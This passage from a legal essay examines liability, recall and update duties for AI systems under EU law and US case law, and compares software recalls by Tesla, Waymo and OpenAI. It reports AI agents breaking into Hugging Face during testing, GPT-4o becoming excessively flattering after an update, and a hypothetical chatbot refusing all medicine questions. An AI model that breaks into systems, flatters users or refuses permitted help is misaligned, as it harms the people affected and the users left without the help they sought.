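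The new rules also do not cover older products. As first published, Article 2 applied to products released "after 9 December 2026", while the 1985 law remained in force for those released before that date. Neither law covered products released on 9 December. A correction of 7 May 2026 changed the wording to "after 8 December 2026".

Many chatbots were on the market well before then. A minor update in 2027 probably leaves one of them under the old law, but a substantial modification should bring it under the new one. Claimants will say that replacing the underlying model is a substantial modification, and companies may reply that their risk assessments foresaw regular replacements.

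### National laws

The German federal government's bill of February 2026, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), follows the Directive closely on control and missing updates. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, listed the final parliamentary vote for 8 October. The governing coalition announced that week that the Bundestag had passed the law (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), in time for the start date of 9 December. The law covers apps and AI systems from that date (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

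Under Article 9, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the maker to disclose evidence. The German government expects about 1,000 such requests a year and allows companies 40 minutes of work for each, at a total cost of about €26,000. This estimate looks optimistic for AI, because a provider that has to retrieve months of conversations and explain which version of its model produced them will need much longer.

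Austria is late in implementing the Directive. Its draft law was open for consultation until 12 November, and the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). An injured person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until Austria implements the Directive, its courts can interpret existing law in line with it as far as the wording of that law allows, and a victim who is still worse off because of the delay might have a claim against the Austrian state.

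### Where the actual duties come from

Other laws give makers duties after release whether or not anybody is hurt. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. A provider that has reason to think a system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days.

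These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The mushroom app and many ordinary chatbots would probably not count as high-risk anyway.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have separate duties to reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, as Risto Uuk of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute explained to Jahangir in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026).

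Under *Recital 31* of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), a lack of security updates can trigger liability under the Directive, but the duty to supply them comes from the Act. Makers of connected hardware and software must handle vulnerabilities during a support period, normally at least five years. Where applicable, security updates must install automatically by default, with an easy way to opt out. Most of these requirements apply from 11 December 2027. The duty to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting began on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission announced in *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026).

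This Act is about security. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which does not describe a model that mistakes death caps for edible mushrooms. It is less suited to hosted AI than the Directive. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)454* records that the original proposal left out software supplied purely as an online service, except for remote processing that a product needs in order to work. A chatbot's phone app and the servers behind it would probably be covered, but a chatbot that people use only through a website might not be.

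German law imposes a broader duty, which courts developed in negligence cases under section 823 of the Civil Code. A manufacturer must monitor its products in use by following up complaints and searching for accident reports and new research. It must respond to dangers, often with a warning. In 1986 the Federal Court of Justice held that a manufacturer may also have to watch for dangers from other companies' accessories, in a case about a motorcyclist who died riding a Honda fitted with another company's handlebar fairing. A court could extend that reasoning to third-party tools that people connect to an AI model.

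The new German statute leaves this liability in place, and the federal government stresses that it requires fault. This liability is harder to prove than a claim under the Directive, but it can cover products released before December 2026 and damage to business property. It is also the closest European counterpart to the US duty to warn, and it goes further by making observation a separate duty.

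### When a breach counts as evidence of a defect

Breaking a safety rule can also make it easier for a claimant to get compensation. Under Article 10(2)(b), a court must presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows that it did not comply with mandatory safety requirements meant to protect against the risk of the damage suffered. The maker may rebut the presumption.

The victim in the mushroom case could not rely on the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act, because they begin weeks after his injury in November 2027. Even if he were injured a year later, a breach of that Act would not help him, because its rules are meant to stop attackers, not to prevent errors in identifying mushrooms. It would be different if a hacker had used an unpatched vulnerability to change the app's labels. The victim could instead rely on the EU's general product safety rules, which already apply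 and which recital 46 names as a possible basis for the presumption.

The same recital mentions products that lack the logging functions the law requires. Once the postponed rules apply, a high-risk AI system without the required logs could therefore be presumed defective. It is less clear whether the presumption would apply when a provider only files an incident report late, because it depends on the product's failure to comply rather than the company's.

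A court must also presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence, even if the claimant cannot point to a breach. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of such technology and says that claimants should not have to explain how an AI system works.

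### The dispute over new liability rules

In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

The argument resumed after AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. In a European Parliament debate on 22 October, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a big mistake, and the Green Kim van Sparrentak asked for a liability act that covers testing and development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a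 full rulebook. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had also said the Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents, according to Jahangir.

Neither side's argument quite addresses the gap in liability. The AI Act lets authorities investigate and fine companies, but it gives victims no right to compensation. Van Sparrentak compared AI with a phone charger that explodes at home, but the new Directive covers AI products that injure consumers at home. It does not cover a European company whose systems an AI agent damages during a test, because the victim is not a natural person and the developer may not have released the agent. That company would have to prove fault under national law. The 2022 proposal might have made fault easier to prove, but it would not have made developers strictly liable for their experiments.

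## Recall, retrofit and withdrawal of AI systems

US courts are much less willing to make a company take back a dangerous product than to make it send a warning. Section 11 of the Third Restatement makes a seller liable for failing to recall a product only if a government body has specifically ordered the recall or the seller has started one voluntarily. Even then, the injured person must show that the seller failed to act reasonably in carrying out the recall. Knowing of a danger does not by itself make a seller liable under section 11, though the seller may have a duty to warn under section 10.

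Most courts that have considered the question have rejected a general duty to recall. The Drug and Device Law blogger Bexis, who writes from the defendants' side, lists such decisions from more than thirty states, involving products from toasters to firearms. Many are federal courts' predictions of state law, which do not bind the states' own judges.

### Why courts leave recalls to regulators

The Kentucky Supreme Court's *Ostendorf v. Clark Equipment Co.* (2003) contains the fullest explanation. In 1994 a baggage tug hit Michael Ostendorf's forklift at an airport, and the forklift tipped over and pinned his foot. The forklift, a 1980 model, had no restraint to hold the driver in. Within three years of building it, Clark had developed a seat with a restraint and offered to fit it to older forklifts for free. Clark said it had written to Ostendorf's employer, Delta Airlines, but Delta denied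 receiving the letter.

The court held that Clark had no duty to retrofit a forklift that was not defective when sold. One reason was that a retrofit campaign can cost millions of dollars, and an agency can study the costs and benefits across the whole market, while a court sees only one accident. The court gave more weight to a second reason, that the duty would be superfluous. If the forklift was unreasonably dangerous when sold, Ostendorf could win an ordinary design claim, and his design claims were already going ahead. If it looked dangerous only because of later technology, a duty to retrofit would punish Clark for inventing a better seat.

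The Kentucky court also rejected section 11's rule on voluntary recalls. It feared that liability for a well-meant but incomplete campaign would lead companies to wait for a government order that might never come. It required proof that the campaign had increased the danger, that somebody had relied on the campaign, or that Clark had taken over a duty that Delta owed. Ostendorf could hardly show reliance, because Delta said it never received the letter.

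*Adams v Genie Industries, Inc.*, decided by the New York Court of Appeals in 2010, illustrates how a duty to recall or retrofit can be superfluous. Walter Adams fell about 12 feet when a personnel lift tipped over in 1997. Genie had sold the lift in 1986 with detachable stabilising legs, which Adams's employer had apparently lost. An expert showed that switches costing $20 to $25 each could have stopped the lift from running without them. The court upheld the verdict that the design was defective, but said the jury should not have considered whether Genie was negligent in failing to recall or retrofit the lift. Adams had identified nothing that Genie learned after the sale. The court said that these facts did not justify creating a new duty, which leaves a little room for one in a case where the maker did learn something after the sale.

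These reasons apply unevenly to AI. The provider of a hosted model does not have to trace anybody or send out mechanics, although it still has to develop and test a fix. Deferring to agencies makes sense for cars, but no federal agency has a comparable general power to recall chatbots, so for now deferring would often mean that nobody decides whether a recall is needed. The argument that the duty is superfluous depends on the product staying as it was when sold, but an update can make a safe chatbot dangerous. Kentucky's worry about discouraging improvements applies better to AI, because AI companies often release safer models.

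### California's exception and the "controlling relationship"

California allows the claim that Kentucky rejected. In 1981 Badger Construction Equipment sold a crane without a device that helps prevent the hook from running up into the tip of the boom. The device was optional until October 1988, when Badger made it standard on new cranes. Badger did not try to fit it to older cranes or tell their owners about the change. Eight months later, an accident with the 1981 crane injured a shipyard worker, Jesus Hernandez. The jury found no design defect but attributed 20 percent of the fault to Badger for negligence.

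In *Hernandez v. Badger Construction Equipment Co.* (1994), Badger argued that these findings contradicted each other. The California Court of Appeal disagreed, because the crane could have been acceptable by 1981 standards and Badger could still have been careless in 1988.

A developer that keeps an old model running after launching a safer one has reason to worry about *Hernandez*. Suppose a company's new chatbot recognises suicidal users and directs them to help, while its old one, still available to paying customers, does not. A plaintiff could cite the new safeguard as evidence that the company should have retrofitted or withdrawn the old chatbot. Because the company runs the old chatbot itself, it would not have to locate the product first, as Badger had to locate its cranes.

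California's standard jury instruction for these claims, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1223* (2025), requires the plaintiff to prove that:

- the company knew or should have known that the product was likely to be dangerous in foreseeable use;
- it became aware of the defect after the sale;
- a reasonable company would have recalled or retrofitted the product;
- its failure to do so was a substantial factor in causing the harm.

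The notes to the instruction cite a case in which a manufacturer could be negligent even though it had offered owners a fix for $500. They also cite a ruling that a manufacturer is not automatically free from liability when a customer ignores a recall notice. That ruling could matter to the maker of an AI app whose users keep postponing an update.

Bexis nevertheless counts California among the states that reject recall claims, because the state's Supreme Court held in *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993) that a company was not liable for leaving an over-the-counter medicine on the market. In that case, however, the Food and Drug Administration had decided that warnings were sufficient while researchers did more studies. A chatbot company will rarely have such a decision to rely on. California's position matters more than most other states' because a San Francisco court is handling the coordinated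 suits against OpenAI.

Even courts that reject a general duty to repair or recall have left open the possibility that makers who keep control of a product have one. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc.* (1995) concerned a metal-bending machine from 1964 that crushed a worker's thumb in 1986. The court refused to impose a duty to repair or recall "absent some assumption of a duty or some controlling relationship". Two service calls and about thirty mailings in more than twenty years did not amount to such a relationship. The court contrasted these facts with two aviation cases. In one, the manufacturer had agreed to examine an aircraft for possible catastrophic faults. In the other, Bell Helicopter's authorised service station had owned a used helicopter and resold it without fitting a safer tail rotor.

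The provider of a hosted model has more control than any of these manufacturers. However, the Michigan judges said only that this plaintiff had not proved a controlling relationship, not that they would recognise the duty if they found one.

### Does a hosted model's provider have to update it?

Smith uses this idea of control to argue that connected products may create a duty to update, by which he means both recalls and retrofits. He also argues that updates and subscriptions can amount to repeated sales. If a company updates the software in a home security system a year after selling it, a court might judge the software as of the date of the update. The company would then be liable for faults the update introduced, and possibly for faults it could have fixed but did not.

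In the earlier example, the provider of a hypothetical health chatbot discovers a dosing error in the eighth month. If it releases an update in the ninth month without fixing the error, anyone harmed afterwards could bring an ordinary design claim based on what the provider knew by then, without needing a duty to recall.

If only updates count as new sales, a provider that does nothing in the ninth month is better off than one that makes an unrelated improvement. A court could avoid that result by treating each month's subscription, or each conversation, as a new supply.

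That approach would also make the cases against recall less useful to providers. Those cases mostly concern machines that the maker no longer had, and refusing to make a company recall old cranes does not imply that it may keep supplying dangerous ones. Pennsylvania's courts have generally rejected a duty to recall, yet *Lance v. Wyeth* allows liability for continuing to supply a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. Withdrawing a hosted model is more like ending supply than recalling a crane. However, the Pennsylvania standard covers only products too harmful for any user, and a chatbot that endangers a few users while helping many others would probably not qualify.

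Smith also suggests that some remote updates are "virtual recalls", which a company must carry out with reasonable care once it begins. If the health chatbot's provider announced a fix and applied it to the website but forgot the phone app, a user of the app would have a plausible claim in a state that follows section 11. But this argument does not oblige anyone to start a fix. It also extends the Restatement's reasoning that a voluntary recall usually prevents a compulsory one, which hardly applies to a chatbot that no agency was going to recall. Smith accepts that not every update is a recall.

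His argument from control is the most convincing of the three for hosted AI. He tests it against conditions that Douglas Richmond, who opposes the duty, drew from the few cases recognising it. The danger must be too serious for a warning to protect people, and the manufacturer must be able to find the users and regain control of the product. A hosted provider never lost control of its product, and a user whom a chatbot has drawn into a delusion may well dismiss a warning about it, so changing the chatbot may be the only effective remedy.

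Smith concedes that courts may still prefer to leave new duties to legislatures, and that a duty to update could discourage companies from selling updatable products. He responds to the concern about discouraging updatable products by suggesting that the inability to receive updates might itself be a design defect. A company that hosts a model can't easily make it impossible to update, but it could give up control by publishing the weights.

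### What software recalls have achieved

Car regulation offers the best evidence of how a compulsory recall system deals with software. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) spent two years investigating Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs a driver's constant supervision. The investigation covered roughly 1,000 crashes. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), the agency raised its concerns in meetings that began on 16 October 2023, and Tesla filed a recall eight weeks later, on 12 December. Tesla estimated in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) that all 2,031,220 cars covered by the recall had the defect. Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent drivers from misusing it.

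Tesla sent the fix over the air. It had reached 94 percent of the cars by the middle of 2024 (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838*, 2025) and 98.8 percent by the end of 2025, leaving 23,728 cars without it (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838*, 2026).

Those figures count the cars that received the software but don't measure whether it worked. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. By then, cars with the fix had been involved in at least 20 crashes, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). When the agency's testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it, according to ABC17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's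 recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot was adequate*. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Transport Topics that Tesla had tried to do as little as it could get away with (*NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*).

Waymo's driverless taxis are a closer parallel to a hosted model, because the company runs the fleet itself and needs no owner's consent to update it. Waymo has largely used recalls to publicly record repairs it had already made. In December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other because they misjudged how it would move while being towed. Waymo began updating its cars nine days later, finished in January, and filed a recall of 444 vehicles in February. In May 2025, it recalled 1,212 vehicles over collisions with gates and chains, a problem it had addressed in software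 the year before.

Waymo's control of its fleet did not guarantee that a repair would work. In December 2025 the company recalled about 3,000 vehicles because they could drive past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported further violations after Waymo said it had updated the software.

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, more quickly and without a recall order. The update of 25 April 2025 made the model excessively flattering and too ready to endorse what users said. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions within days, and on 28 April began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later said that its automated tests and small-scale trials with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

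OpenAI's rollback was much faster than Tesla's fix, but OpenAI had a previous version ready, while Tesla had to design something new. The rollback also did nothing for people who had already acted on the flattering model's advice and would have needed a warning.

### What makes an AI model hard to recall

The developer of an open-weight model can take down the download page, but existing copies stay in use. Under California's instruction, a plaintiff would have to show that a reasonable developer would have attempted a recall and that the attempt would probably have prevented the injury. This is difficult to show if the copy that caused the harm was on a stranger's computer months before anyone discovered the danger. The claim is stronger if that copy was downloaded after the developer knew of the danger.

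Withdrawing a hosted model can disrupt other businesses that build on it. A hospital supplier may have spent months testing its software with one version, and a sudden replacement could break that software. Providers therefore often keep old versions available for a transition period. This is sensible when a version is merely outdated, but if the version is dangerous, the provider is knowingly continuing to supply it. Ordinary users also become attached to particular versions. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people objected that the company restored the model for paying users within days.

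A hurried fix can also create a new fault. The health chatbot's provider could stop the chatbot from giving wrong doses in an hour by making it refuse every question about medicines. A parent with a feverish child would then get no answer, even though the old answer would almost always have been right. A court judging whether the provider acted reasonably would have to allow some time for testing. In the meantime, the provider could block only questions about the affected medicine.

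Companies may also hesitate to recall a product because doing so looks like admitting that it was defective. Under Article 7(2)(g) of the Directive, courts in the European Union must consider any recall or "any other relevant intervention relating to product safety" when deciding whether a product was defective. Recital 34 adds that such an intervention does not by itself create a presumption of a defect. Since a later update also does not prove a defect on its own, a company has some reason to describe a withdrawal as a routine update. The label should make little difference, because Article 7(2)(g) is not limited to recalls.

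US states differ on whether plaintiffs may use a company's later safety improvements as evidence. Kentucky allows it in product cases, as the Kentucky Supreme Court noted, while an Arizona statute bars such improvements as direct evidence of a defect. In *Hernandez*, Badger's decision to make its safety device standard was central to the case against it, but it counted against Badger because the company improved its new cranes and did nothing about the old ones. The lesson for an AI company is to fix both its new systems and those already in use. A company that leaves a dangerous model running to avoid creating evidence also risks more injuries, and its internal messages about that choice would be more damaging evidence than the recall.

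### Proposals in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. That would settle whether a chatbot is a product, but it would not by itself create a duty to recall one. The forklift in Ostendorf was clearly a product, and the court still found no duty to retrofit it.

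Bills on frontier AI (the most capable models) could change more by giving an agency the role that courts keep saying belongs to agencies. The three main proposals before Congress in early December 2026, none of which is law, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

For section 11, it matters whether such a power extends to models already in use, because an order to withdraw a released model would probably count as a recall, while an order not to release one does not. If so, a provider that carried out the withdrawal carelessly could owe damages to the people it injured, on top of any penalty from the regulator. If the model had open weights, the developer could obey the order in full while thousands of copies kept running.
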